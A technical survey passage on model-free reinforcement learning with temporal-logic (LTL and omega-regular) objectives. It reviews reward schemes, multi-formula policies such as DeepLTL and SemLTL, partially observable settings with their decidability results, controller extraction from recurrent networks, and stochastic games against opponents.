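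*Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (Shao and Kwiatkowska, 2023) combines these updates with a modified version of the two-discount-factor reward. A counter records how many accepting states the run has visited, up to a maximum K. An accepting visit at counter value n gives a reward Rₙ of at most U, with discount factor 1 − Rₙ. If all the rewards equal U, this is the method of Bozkurt and colleagues with γ_B = 1 − U. In the experiments, the reward grows with n, so the first accepting visits bring little reward. This helps when an easy path passes through a few accepting states and then reaches a dead end.

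They prove that the method is correct if U is small enough and γ is close enough to 1. They recommend U = 1/C, where C is the expected number of accepting visits a policy makes before it fails. This value is not always small enough. In the earlier example, one path makes 20 accepting visits and then always fails, while the alternative succeeds with probability 0.5. With U = 1/20 for every visit, the failing path has a value of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64, so the learner prefers it.

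They also suggest bounding C by the number of states divided by p_min, which can be far too low. Suppose a robot leaves an accepting region only after ten successful moves in a row, each with probability 1/2, and every failure returns it to the start. It stays for 2,046 steps on average, but with 11 states the bound is 22.

The measured gain is still large. On an 8 × 8 frozen lake, the robot had to keep returning to one of two camps and never fall into a hole. With counterfactual updates, it learned about both camps from every real step and reached the optimal policy after about 150,000 steps. The methods of Hahn, Bozkurt, Hasanbeig and their colleagues had barely begun to converge after 1.2 million. The saving is at least eightfold, and the updates seem to account for most of it, since the robot did equally well without the counter.

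The extra updates add computing time. In an office with icy patches, six million steps took 171 seconds with the counter alone and 236 seconds with the counterfactual updates added. But the learner converged in 27.5 seconds with the updates, compared with 96.8 seconds without them. Shao and Kwiatkowska ran each experiment 100 times and used the model checker PRISM to compute the exact satisfaction probability of the learned policies.

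### Rewarding progress toward acceptance

The learner can also compute d(q), the smallest number of automaton transitions from q to acceptance, and give a bonus whenever this distance falls. A plain bonus is dangerous, because an agent that can lose its progress may collect the same bonus again and again. A method that Ng and others published in 1999, and that Shao and Kwiatkowska suggest trying for LTL, charges the agent for lost progress. Let Φ(q) = −d(q), and add to the reward for each step from q to q′ the amount

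γΦ(q′) − Φ(q).

The discounted sum of these amounts is d(q₀) for every run, because consecutive terms cancel and leave only the first. The ranking of policies therefore does not change. For example, let the initial distance be 3 and γ = 0.99. An agent that moves to distance 2 earns 1.02 for that step. An agent that stays at distance 3 forever earns 0.03 per step, and its discounted total is also 3.

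This proof requires γ < 1 at every step. Without a discount between accepting visits, a run that gets stuck halfway keeps its bonus. Suppose a task has three parts, each with a bonus of 1, and finishing the task adds a further reward of 1. One policy finishes with probability 0.5 and otherwise makes no progress, so its expected reward is 0.5 × 4 = 2. Another finishes with probability 0.4 and otherwise gets stuck just before the last part, so its expected reward is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.8. Maximizing expected reward therefore favors the second policy, although it succeeds less often. The designer must choose between a discount, which distorts the objective by itself, and a bonus, which may distort it.

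Formulas with several recurring goals allow another way to give rewards earlier. A generalized Büchi automaton has several accepting sets, and a run must visit each of them infinitely often. For GF a ∧ GF b, one set contains the transitions with a and the other those with b. Converting this automaton into an ordinary Büchi automaton fixes an order, such as a before b, so a visit to b gives no reward when a is the next goal in the order.

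Hasanbeig and colleagues give a reward for visiting each set that the run has not yet visited in the current round, but the automaton's state does not record which sets these are. For GF a ∧ GF b, the automaton needs only one state, so a memoryless policy on the product would always take the same door out of the hallway and visit only one of the two rooms.

Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, add the missing memory by storing one bit in the automaton for each accepting set. A bit changes from 0 to 1 when the run first visits its set, and all bits reset to 0 once the run has visited every set. The agent earns a reward for each newly visited set. They prove that the larger automaton accepts exactly the same runs. With n accepting sets, it can have 2ⁿ − 1 times as many states as the original, which is 3 times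 as many for two sets and 1,023 times as many for ten.

The extra memory does not make the optimal policy worse, but the reward can, because Oura and colleagues discount every step and so can still favor frequent visits over guaranteed ones. They also count a formula as satisfied if its probability is above 0, which is a much weaker goal than maximizing that probability. One can keep their automaton and correct the reward. A run makes infinitely many visits to sets that are new in the current round exactly when it completes infinitely many rounds, so each such visit can serve as an accepting transition of an ordinary Büchi automaton. The biased discount then keeps its guarantee, and the agent still receives several rewards per round.

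### Splitting the task along the automaton's edges

Each edge of the automaton also describes a smaller task, such as "reach a while avoiding c". A learner can train a separate policy for each task and then plan a route through the automaton. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) compares its method with the Logical Options Framework, which learns one policy per subgoal and combines them by searching over automaton states and subgoals.

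Splitting a task into shorter subtasks makes it easier to learn but does not preserve the optimal policy, because each subtask ignores what comes next. Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, give an example with one-way conveyor belts that lead to different rooms. The robot must pick up a parcel and then either a hammer or a wrench, with equal probability, and each tool requires a different room. Both tasks start with the subtask "get a parcel", so a policy for that subtask must choose a room without knowing which tool comes next. It succeeds at most half the time, while a policy that sees the whole formula can always succeed.

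### DeepLTL: one policy for many formulas

These methods usually have to be retrained for each new formula. Those that use a table also need a finite environment. A robot with a continuous position almost never returns to exactly the same state, so the learner has to use a neural network that generalizes between similar states. The usual convergence proofs then no longer apply, because they assume that the learner updates each table entry separately and infinitely often, but one update to a network changes its output for many states.

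*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) addresses both problems by training a single policy network on short instructions. Each training episode starts with a random sequence such as "reach green while avoiding blue, then reach yellow". The agent earns 1 for completing the sequence and −1 for touching something it should avoid, and either outcome ends the episode. The sequences become longer as the agent improves. A second network learns the expected discounted reward for any state and sequence.

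After training, the agent can follow a new formula as follows.

1. Translate the formula into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA).
2. From the current automaton state, search for every path that leads to an accepting cycle.
3. Convert each path into a sequence. At each step, the agent should reach a label that moves the automaton along the path and avoid labels that move it elsewhere. Repeat the cycle a fixed number of times, since the network can read only finite sequences.
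4. Choose the sequence with the highest estimated value and follow it until the automaton state changes. Then go back to step 2.

If the formula allows "green, then blue" or "yellow, then red", the agent compares the two sequences from its current position. It avoids only labels that would lower the estimated value by more than a threshold. Avoiding every label that leads off the chosen path turned out to be too strict, because some detours are harmless.

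Jackermeier and Abate extend the error bound for eventual discounting to policies for many formulas. They then discount every step instead, because they also want the agent to be fast, and they state that the resulting policy may not maximize the satisfaction probability. The penalty of −1 can also lead the agent to choose a sequence that is less likely to succeed. Ignoring the discount, a sequence that succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise hits an obstacle is worth 0.2, while one that succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs out of time is worth 0.5, so the agent chooses the second.

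The search would not be optimal even with perfect value estimates, because the agent commits to one sequence at a time. In the corridor example for FG a ∨ FG b, the search finds one sequence for a and one for b. Going right completes each sequence with probability only 0.5, so the agent follows the sequence for a and goes left, which succeeds with probability 0.9. An agent that goes right and then chooses which sequence to follow always succeeds.

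The experiments used three environments. LetterWorld is a 7 × 7 grid with randomly placed letters, and in ZoneEnv a robot with continuous actions moves between colored zones. FlatWorld is also continuous, and several labels can be true at once. Jackermeier and Abate compared their method with LTL2Action and GCRL-LTL. LTL2Action feeds the formula itself to a network and rewrites the formula as the agent makes progress. GCRL-LTL learns a policy for each label and searches the automaton for a route. Each method trained for 15 million steps.

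On 16 complex formulas that can be settled in finite time, DeepLTL's success rates ranged from 0.86 to 1.00 and averaged 0.96, compared with averages of 0.80 for GCRL-LTL and 0.61 for LTL2Action. DeepLTL also usually took fewer steps. On one LetterWorld formula, for example, DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL both always succeeded, but DeepLTL took about 12 steps and GCRL-LTL about 21.

Jackermeier and Abate report how many rounds the agent completed per episode for six recurring formulas. DeepLTL completed more than GCRL-LTL on every formula, with 17.8 against 6.7 on one in LetterWorld and 4.2 against 3.1 on one in ZoneEnv. LTL2Action cannot handle such formulas. The counts show that the agent can keep going around the cycle, but they measure frequency, which early rewards mistakenly encouraged agents to maximize.

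### Building only the part of the automaton that the agent visits

DeepLTL has to construct the whole automaton and list all its paths to accepting cycles before the agent can move. Abate and colleagues' SemLTL avoids this with a translation that labels each automaton state with the formulas the agent still has to satisfy. The agent can compute the next state from these formulas as needed.

The policy network cannot take arbitrary formulas as input, so SemLTL describes each state by a fixed list of numbers. One of these measures progress. For F red ∧ FG yellow, SemLTL replaces each of the two temporal parts with a true-or-false variable and scores the formula by the fraction of combinations that make it true, which is one in four, or 0.25. After a visit to red, only FG yellow remains, and the score rises to 0.5. The network therefore receives a value of +0.25 for red and 0 for yellow. Other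 numbers describe which labels will matter after a given label. In the conveyor task, SemLTL learned the optimal policy with these other numbers but succeeded only half of the time without them.

This description loses information. The formula F red ∧ G ¬red also scores 0.25, although no run can satisfy it. There are infinitely many formulas, and two with similar numbers need not require similar behavior.

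SemLTL's main advantage is that it can handle large automata. On letter tasks whose automata had 1,072 states on average, the agent constructed about seven states per episode and succeeded 91% of the time. LTL2Action succeeded 12% of the time, and DeepLTL produced no action within ten minutes. When DeepLTL could finish its search, its success rates on finite-horizon formulas were similar to SemLTL's or better. On zone tasks with 83 automaton states on average, DeepLTL succeeded 98% of the time and SemLTL 93%. On infinite-horizon formulas, SemLTL made more accepting visits per episode, for example 18.7 against 14.5 on the simplest zone tasks. SemLTL trains with an ordinary discount, and Abate and colleagues acknowledge that removing the resulting bias would require a different objective.

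### Treating safety separately

For a single formula in continuous control, Manganaris and colleagues combine subgoals with an explicit safety constraint. Their method uses each state of a deterministic Büchi automaton to identify the subgoals that would advance the task and the conditions that would send the automaton into a state from which it can never accept. The agent's network receives the current subgoals as input. After a failed attempt, the learner changes the recorded goal to the place the robot did reach, so the attempt becomes a useful example of how to reach that place.

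A second network estimates the smallest safety margin over the rest of the run, which is negative if the robot will enter an unsafe region. The agent takes the most valuable action among those whose estimated margin is positive.

Manganaris and colleagues prove that the method converges to the best policy under this constraint if the environment is finite. But the constraint applies to the expected margin, so it does not rule out violations in a random environment. If the robot stays 0.5 metres clear of the obstacle with probability 0.9 and goes 0.5 metres into it with probability 0.1, the expected margin is 0.4, so the constraint allows this policy even if a safe one exists. The method also cannot handle FG formulas in general, because deterministic Büchi automata cannot express them.

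They tested it on five tasks with a point robot, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot. After five million steps, its success rates were between 60% and 100%. The Logical Options Framework did well on most tasks without obstacles, but never succeeded more than 15% of the time on tasks with them. Counterfactual updates and shaping work well in small grids, but a reward machine with both succeeded less than 5% of the time on all but one of the 15 combinations of task and robot.

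Relabeling failed attempts made the largest difference. Without it, the average success rate on the four tasks that end fell from 91.5% to 12.9%. The fifth task was to loop between two goals forever while avoiding an obstacle. The three robots succeeded in 62.5%, 82.5% and 77.5% of runs, where success meant completing at least one loop in 1,000 steps without a violation. Manganaris and colleagues also trained a policy for a robot arm in a simulated cabinet with three goals and two obstacles. It succeeded in all 16 simulated trials and then worked on a real arm.

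### Where the methods break on new formulas

*SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) provides 19 variants of letter grids, colored zones and a robot arm for testing methods that follow new formulas. The variants differ in the robot's body, its sensors and whether the zones move. Two of the five methods compared are new to this section. RAD-embeddings first learns a numerical description of finite automata and then trains a policy on it. GenZ-LTL, which the same group developed, shows the policy only the current subgoal and treats everything the agent must avoid as a hard constraint.

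Guo and colleagues tested the agents on finite-horizon formulas drawn in the same way as in training, and on longer ones that the agents had not seen. Each cell of the table gives the success rate for the familiar formulas, then for the new ones.

| Method | Letter grid | Colored zones | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.59 → 0.01 | 0.58 → 0.04 | 0.37 → 0.00 |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.85 → 0.63 | 0.90 → 0.82 |
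| RAD-embeddings | 0.91 → 0.79 | 0.92 → 0.69 | 0.96 → 0.75 |
| DeepLTL | 0.83 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.71 | 0.98 → 0.95 |
| GenZ-LTL | 0.98 → 0.94 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

GenZ-LTL has an advantage on long formulas because it splits every new formula into a series of familiar subgoals, so its policy never has to process the whole formula. This kind of splitting fails in the conveyor task. The weakness probably doesn't show in the letter and zone tasks, since a robot that picks the wrong zone first can usually turn around and loses only time. The methods might rank differently on a benchmark with more irreversible choices.

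Success rates also fell when robots had more complex dynamics, when camera images replaced distance sensors, and when zones moved. When Guo and colleagues tested policies trained on one robot in an environment with several robots, GenZ-LTL's success rate was between 0.69 and 0.80.

Safety was the main problem for infinite-horizon formulas. When a robot had to keep visiting two zones and never enter the other two, DeepLTL broke the safety condition in 34% of episodes, GCRL-LTL in 46% and GenZ-LTL in 4%, with episodes lasting at most 1,000 steps. If GenZ-LTL kept violating the condition at the same rate, only about 2% of its runs would still be safe after 100,000 steps, and the probability of satisfying the formula over an infinite run would be 0. Finite episodes cannot confirm that a policy satisfies an infinite-horizon formula, but these suggest that GenZ-LTL's policy does not.

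### Learning without the automaton

The size of the automaton limits most of these methods, and some tasks have no finite automaton at all. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) replaces the automaton with a network called the predictor, which reads the whole run so far and estimates the probability that the agent will satisfy the specification at some later step. A second network, the actor, chooses actions based on the current state and the numbers that the predictor computes just before its final estimate. After each run, the learner only needs to know whether and when the run satisfied the specification.

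The idea is that a good prediction requires the same memory as the automaton, because the robot's chances of success in the same place should differ depending on which parts of the task are done. Brozovich and colleagues assume that the predictor's error is at most ε, and that for any given place, the success probabilities of any two automaton states are more than 4ε apart under the training policy. They prove that the predictor's output then identifies the automaton state, so an optimal policy exists that uses only what the actor receives. The theorem does not show that training finds this policy, and it covers only specifications that a run satisfies by reaching an accepting state once.

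The assumption can easily fail. Suppose the robot has to visit rooms a and b in either order, and stands halfway between them after visiting one. If its policy is equally good at reaching both, its chance of success is the same whichever room remains, but it has to go in opposite directions in the two cases. The assumption also fails early in training, when the chance of success is close to 0 in every automaton state.

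In practice, the predictor learned the relevant memory. For two formulas on a simulated four-legged robot, a simple classifier could recover the automaton state from the predictor's internal state with more than 99% accuracy. On one of these formulas, Actor-Predictor earned an average reward of 0.091, compared with 0.072 for CyclER, which rewards progress along a path through the automaton, and 0.057 for a method based on counterfactual updates. Actor-Predictor learned more slowly than both because it had neither the automaton nor any intermediate rewards.

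Brozovich and colleagues gave agents a task that no finite automaton can check, because checking it requires counting without limit. The agents had to complete one errand n times and then another errand n times, for any n, and the reward was n. Actor-Predictor reached n = 9 in four of five training runs and n = 1 in the fifth. CyclER reached only n = 2, using a 137-state automaton that could count to 15. Since n = 1 already satisfies the specification, this experiment measured how well the agents maximized n rather than how reliably they satisfied the specification.

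The learner also replaces each run's reward R by exp(βR), with β = 10, so that rare successes count for more. This does not change which policy is best if R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, but it strongly favors risky policies if R counts completions. A policy that always completes the task exactly once has an expected transformed reward of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A policy that completes the task twice with probability 1/10,000, and otherwise never, has an expected transformed reward of about 48,500, so the learner would favor it even though it almost always fails.

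## Temporal objectives when the state is hidden

All the methods so far assume that the agent can see the environment's state. Real robots often can't, for example when two corridors look the same to a camera. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) models this situation. After each step, the agent receives an observation o with probability Ω(s, o) instead of seeing the new state s, so its policy can use only its past actions and observations.

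An agent that knows the model's probabilities can summarize this history in a belief, which assigns a probability to each state. If the agent has belief b, takes action a and receives observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

b′(s′) = Ω(s′, o) · Σₛ P(s, a, s′) b(s) / c,

where c makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The belief contains everything in the history that helps to predict the future, so one can treat the POMDP as an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs. However, there are infinitely many beliefs, while most of the theorems so far rely on a finite number of states.

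### Two doors

Suppose a robot stands in front of two doors. One leads to a goal and the other to a trap, and both arrangements are equally likely. The robot can go through a door or look first. Each look independently points to the correct door with probability 0.85. The formula is ¬trap U goal, so the robot must reach the goal without entering the trap.

| When the robot opens the favored door | Average number of looks | Probability of success | Value with discount 0.9 per look |
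|---|---|---|---|
| at once, at random | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| after one look | 1 | 0.85 | 0.765 |
| after three looks, by majority | 3 | 0.94 | 0.685 |
| when one door leads by two looks | 2.7 | 0.970 | 0.738 |
| when one door leads by three looks | 4.2 | 0.995 | 0.649 |

By waiting for a larger lead before it opens a door, the robot can bring its probability of success arbitrarily close to 1. No policy reaches 1, because the robot must open a door to succeed and all its looks could have been wrong. So no policy is optimal. In a finite MDP with visible states, by contrast, an optimal policy always exists.

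The discounted problem does have an optimal policy, under which the robot stops at some finite lead for every discount factor below 1. Because discounting favors speed, a factor of 0.9 per look makes the robot stop after one look and fail 15% of the time. At 0.99, it waits for a lead of three.

### When the agent does not know its automaton's state

In the product MDP, the learner uses the current label to look up the automaton's next state, which it cannot do if the label is hidden. Suppose a robot has to pick up a parcel and then go to the office. Each attempt to grip the parcel works with probability 0.8, and the robot has no sensor in its gripper. After one attempt, the automaton is in the state "has parcel" with probability 0.8, and after two attempts with probability 0.96 (assuming the second attempt never drops the parcel). If the robot knows these probabilities, it can keep a belief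 over pairs of environment state and automaton state.

Hidden labels cause a more serious problem for LDBAs. In the earlier corridor example for FG a ∨ FG b, suppose the robot can't tell apart the two rooms on the right. Going right still satisfies the formula with probability 1, but the robot has to guess which label to claim, so the product gives this policy a value of 0.5. Going left and claiming a has a value of 0.9, so the best policy in the product goes left and needlessly fails 10% of the time.

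An automaton that is good for MDPs may therefore not be good for POMDPs. Deterministic Rabin and parity automata avoid this problem because they require no guesses. The problem also disappears in this example if the robot can see the labels, because it can read the room's label before making its claim.

### What a program can decide

Even with exact probabilities, some questions about POMDPs are undecidable, which means that no program can answer them correctly for every model. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that one such question is whether some policy reaches a target with a probability above a given threshold. They built on earlier work about probabilistic automata, which are POMDPs where every state looks the same. They also proved that no program can approximate the best probability for every model. Even when that probability is guaranteed to be either at least 0.9 or at most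 0.1, no program can always decide which. Gimbert and Oualhadj proved in 2010 that it is also undecidable whether policies can get arbitrarily close to probability 1, as they can with the two doors.

More can be decided if the question is whether a policy can succeed with probability exactly 1. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) completed the classification below, where "exponential" means that the problem is complete for exponential time.

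| Objective | Probability 1, any policy | Probability 1, finite memory | Probability above 0, any policy | Probability above a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Büchi, such as GF charger | exponential | exponential | undecidable | undecidable |
| Co-Büchi, such as FG home | undecidable | exponential | exponential | undecidable |
| Parity, which covers all of LTL | undecidable | exponential | undecidable | undecidable |

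Baier, Bertrand and Größer proved in 2008 that the first and third columns contain undecidable cases. The new results concern finite-memory policies, which Chatterjee and colleagues argue are the ones that matter in practice because every real controller has finite memory. If some finite-memory policy satisfies a parity objective with probability 1, then one with at most 2^(3d|S|) memory states does, where d is the number of priorities and |S| the number of states. With ten states and two priorities, the bound is about 10¹⁸ memory states.

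Requiring probability 1 can be too strict. In the two-door example, no controller succeeds with probability 1, but one with seven memory states can wait for a lead of four and succeed with probability 0.999.

A simpler algorithm would keep only the set of states the agent could be in, without their probabilities. There are finitely many such sets, so they form a finite MDP. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can give the wrong probability. Suppose a robot without sensors starts at home, and at each step it may drift into a corridor that it can never leave. It could still be at home, so after the first step the set is always {home, corridor}. If the algorithm counts this set as a visit to home, it will compute that GF home holds with probability 1, although the true probability is 0. If it counts the set as a visit to the corridor, it will compute 0 in an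 environment where the robot keeps drifting back home and the true probability is 1.

Belly and colleagues avoid this by assuming that, whatever the agent does, it learns its exact state again and again with probability 1. A system that resets at random moments and signals each reset has this property. Under this assumption, if each set is given the highest priority among its states, any policy that succeeds with probability 1 in the MDP of sets also succeeds in the POMDP. In the two-door example, if one look in a hundred showed the goal unmistakably, the robot could wait for such a look and succeed with probability 1.

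Such a revelation can take a long time. In one family of models with n + 2 states, the agent needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 steps before one is possible.

Belly and colleagues also compared their exact algorithm with three deep reinforcement learning methods on a version of the two-door problem with revelations. None matched it, even though they received the set of possible states as input. But the learning methods were trained for only 10,000 steps with default settings, while the exact algorithm was given the whole model.

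### Uncertain probabilities as a game

*Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) extends such results to models that give only a range for each transition probability. The goal is a policy that works even if an adversary picks new probabilities from these ranges at every step.

A POMDP with uncertain probabilities can be turned into a game in which the agent and an adversary take turns. Suppose an action succeeds with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9. After the agent chooses that action, the adversary picks 0.7 or 0.9, and it can produce any value in between by picking at random. The game is only linearly larger than the model. Conversely, every such game with hidden states is equivalent to a POMDP with uncertain probabilities, so complexity bounds for one apply to the other.

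If the adversary sees the true state and the agent doesn't, deciding whether the agent can succeed with probability 1 takes exponential time for safety, reachability and Büchi objectives. The same question is undecidable for co-Büchi and general omega-regular objectives. If the adversary also sees only part of the state, the problem is open for reachability and Büchi objectives. Threshold questions are undecidable for all these objectives, even safety.

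All of these questions are decidable if both sides see the state, and the threshold questions are then in NP ∩ coNP. The undecidability therefore comes from the hidden state rather than from uncertain probabilities alone.

The adversary can still make the agent's task much harder. If each look at the doors is right with a probability between 0.6 and 0.85, the robot must wait for a lead of 12 instead of 3 to guarantee success with probability 0.99. If the range includes 0.5, looking cannot guarantee any improvement over guessing.

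### Which guarantees carry over

For any fixed finite-memory policy, the environment, the automaton and the policy's memory together form a finite Markov chain. The sink probability of Hahn and colleagues therefore still approaches the satisfaction probability as ζ approaches 1, and the same holds for the two-discount reward of Bozkurt and colleagues. However, the proof that a single parameter setting ranks all policies correctly fails. It relies on a smallest gap between the satisfaction probabilities of finitely many policies, but the two-door problem has infinitely many relevant policies, with probabilities that approach 1. A threshold still exists if the designer fixes the number of memory states and allows only deterministic controllers, of which there are finitely many.

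The average-reward translation in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* assumes that the state is visible, because its reward machine has to check whether the agent takes the prescribed action in each state.

The PAC guarantee for finitary formulas still holds if the learner finds out after each training episode whether it succeeded. The learner can treat each history of actions and observations as a state. But with three actions and two observations, there are about 60 million possible histories after ten steps.

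Knowing p_min no longer gives a PAC guarantee, even for reachability. Suppose an algorithm could use p_min to compute a sufficient number of samples and then return a nearly optimal finite-state controller. Given a known POMDP, a program could compute the algorithm's output for every possible set of samples, along with the exact success probability of each controller. It could then distinguish POMDPs whose best success probability is at least 0.9 from those where it is at most 0.1, which no program can do, by the theorem of Madani, Hanks and Condon.

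### Running the automaton on beliefs

*Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Constraints for Partially-Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Bozkurt and Pajic, 2021) combines beliefs with an LDBA. Each state of the product is a pair (b, q) of a belief and an automaton state. The automaton reads statements about the belief, such as "the probability of being at home is above 0.8", instead of the hidden labels. Because the agent computes the belief, it always knows the automaton's state.

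This changes the objective. Suppose the robot with the two doors receives no observation after it goes through one, and its formula is "eventually, the probability of being at the goal is above 0.8". Looking once before choosing a door is enough to satisfy this formula with certainty, because the robot assigns probability 0.85 to being at the goal once it has gone through, even though it is in the trap 15% of the time.

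Their method uses the formula to constrain an agent that maximizes a separate discounted reward. The agent learns two value functions on the product, one for the reward and one for the probability of satisfying the formula. Apart from random exploration, it takes only actions whose estimated satisfaction probability is 1.

The agent needs the transition and observation probabilities to update its belief, although Wang and colleagues present this as learning with unknown probabilities. Their convergence proof also has gaps. They assume that the satisfaction probability is a piecewise-linear convex function of the belief. But if an agent's belief never changes, its probability of satisfying the formula above jumps from 0 to 1 as the belief in the goal passes 0.8, so the function is not convex. They also give every accepting pair the value 1, although a Büchi condition requires the agent to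 visit accepting pairs infinitely often. They report no experiments.

### Recurrent networks

If the probabilities are unknown, the agent can use a recurrent neural network in place of a belief. The network updates a list of numbers after each observation and can learn to store whatever helps predict reward. *Model-free Motion Planning of Autonomous Agents for Complex Tasks* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2023) uses such a network for Q-learning on the product of a POMDP and a generalized LDBA.

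They assume that the agent receives every label correctly, even though its observations of its position are noisy, so it knows the automaton's state. One recurrent network reads the last five observations, another reads the last three automaton states, and further layers combine the two into Q-values. The agent receives a reward for reaching accepting states, with an ordinary discount. For recurring tasks, it receives the reward only when the automaton changes state, because otherwise it could collect the reward repeatedly without completing the next part of the task.

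In a 10 × 10 grid, the robot moved as intended with probability 0.9. It observed its correct cell with probability 0.9 and a neighboring cell otherwise. It had to repeatedly visit a cell labeled a and then one labeled b without entering a trap. Training took 15,000 episodes of 600 steps each. In a second test, a simulated robot in an office of 16 cells had to carry documents from the printer to one of two offices. It saw what was on all four sides of its cell, but some cells looked alike, so there were only 13 different observations. When it could see only one randomly chosen side at a time, it wandered back and forth in the hallway before it found the printer.

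Li and colleagues report reward curves and sample paths that complete the tasks, but no satisfaction probabilities. A few successful rounds are weak evidence that a policy satisfies an infinite-horizon formula.

For another task, (GF a ∨ GF b) ∧ G ¬c, the program made the automaton's jump at random once per episode, rather than having the network learn when to make it. This does little harm where the robot can reach both a and b, but it would fail in an environment where only one is available.

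### Extracting a controller that can be checked

A recurrent network has infinitely many possible memory states, so a model checker can't compute its satisfaction probability directly. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) therefore converts the network into a finite-state controller, which is a policy with a fixed number of memory states. The check requires a known POMDP.

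1. Add a layer that rounds the network's memory to a few values, each −1, 0 or 1. With B values there are at most 3ᴮ memory states.
2. Simulate the network and record how its memory changes after each action and observation. This gives the controller's transition table.
3. Combine the controller with the POMDP into a finite Markov chain and compute the exact probability of satisfying the formula.
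4. If this probability is too low, examine the controller's choices in the states responsible. If they are close to random, train the network further from those states. Otherwise, allow more memory.

In one example, three states look the same, and a controller with one memory state that always goes up reaches the goal with probability 1/3. The method detects that this controller's choices are not random and adds a second memory state. The new controller alternates between up and down and meets the required probability of 0.9.

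Carr and colleagues tested the method on tasks where a robot had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. With 256 states, the extracted controller succeeded with probability 0.92, compared with 0.93 for a conventional solver. The solver ran out of memory on larger versions, while the new method achieved 0.98 on one with 160,000 states. They say that their results are within 2% of the optimum, but on two of their cost-minimization tasks, the cost was 9% and 10% above the best value in their table.

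The network's additional training data are also questionable, because they come from a policy that has access to the true state. At the two doors, such a policy would open the correct door at once, so the data would contain no examples of looking.

In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) instead train the recurrent network by trial and error, so it can discover that gathering information about the hidden state helps. They then train a second network with a fixed number of memory states to imitate the first, and extract the controller from it. Their method handles reachability and rewards collected on the way to a target, but not recurring tasks. The table compares it with SAYNT, a leading solver that works directly on the model, on the three largest reachability tasks. Each method had about 30 minutes.

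| Task | States | SAYNT | Network, estimated by simulation | Extracted controller, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Evade | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

The extracted controllers needed only three memory states. On a smaller task with 11,000 states, SAYNT did clearly better. The exact values measure what each controller achieves but not how far it is from the best possible. For reachability, a program that tries larger and larger controllers gets arbitrarily close to the best probability, but because of the undecidability results, it cannot always compute how close it is.

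Hudák and colleagues also look for a single controller that works in every model in a finite set. After each round of training, a program finds the model in which the current controller does worst and adds it to the training set. On a drone task with 3,200 models, the worst-case success probability was typically 0.59, compared with 0.01 for an earlier method. Unlike the adversary of Latha and colleagues, the environment cannot switch between models during a run. The computed probability is a guarantee for each of the 3,200 models, but not for a drone whose behavior matches none of them.

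## Temporal objectives against and alongside other agents

So far, mostly chance has stood between the agent and its objective. A robot may also share its environment with competitors or attackers who respond to what it does. The usual model is a turn-based stochastic game, an MDP in which each state belongs either to the controller or to an opponent, and the owner of the current state chooses the action. The value of an omega-regular objective φ is the highest satisfaction probability that the controller can secure against every opponent,

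max over μ of min over ν of P(φ holds under μ and ν),

where μ is the controller's policy and ν the opponent's. In a finite game, the value stays the same if the opponent has to commit to a policy first.

*Learning Optimal Strategies for Temporal Tasks in Stochastic Games* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with the formula FG charging. If the robot goes down from the entrance, it always reaches a charger, but the opponent can repeatedly push it from there into a workspace. If it goes up, it gets stuck with probability 0.1 in a spot where it charges forever, and otherwise reaches the same charger. Going down therefore has value 0 and going up has value 0.1, so the optimal choice is to go up, although against this opponent the robot satisfies the formula only if it gets stuck.

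The opponent may need memory to stop the robot from satisfying its objective. Suppose the formula is (FG working ∧ GF charging) ∨ FG charging, and the robot both works and charges at its station. At each visit, the opponent can switch the robot off for one step, so that it only charges, or push it into the workspace for one step, so that it only works. If the opponent always makes the same choice, the robot satisfies the formula, but if it alternates between the two, the robot satisfies neither half.

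### An opponent that waits for the guess

An LDBA that works in every MDP can fail in a game. Consider FG a ∨ GF ¬a, which every run satisfies, and an automaton that must jump either to a part that accepts if a holds from then on or to a part that accepts if ¬a holds infinitely often. The controller chooses the jump, and the opponent chooses at each step whether a holds. If the controller jumps to the first part, the opponent makes a false once, and if it jumps to the second, the opponent keeps a true forever. If the controller never jumps, the automaton never accepts. The product therefore has value 0, although the true value is 1.

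In an MDP, the controller can wait until the run settles into a set of states it keeps revisiting, then check whether *a* is false in any of them. An opponent never has to settle, because it can base its next move on the automaton's state.

A translator that recognized the formula as always true would avoid the problem by returning a one-state automaton. But the same problem occurs with FG a ∨ GF b, which is not always true, if the opponent chooses between a and b at each step.

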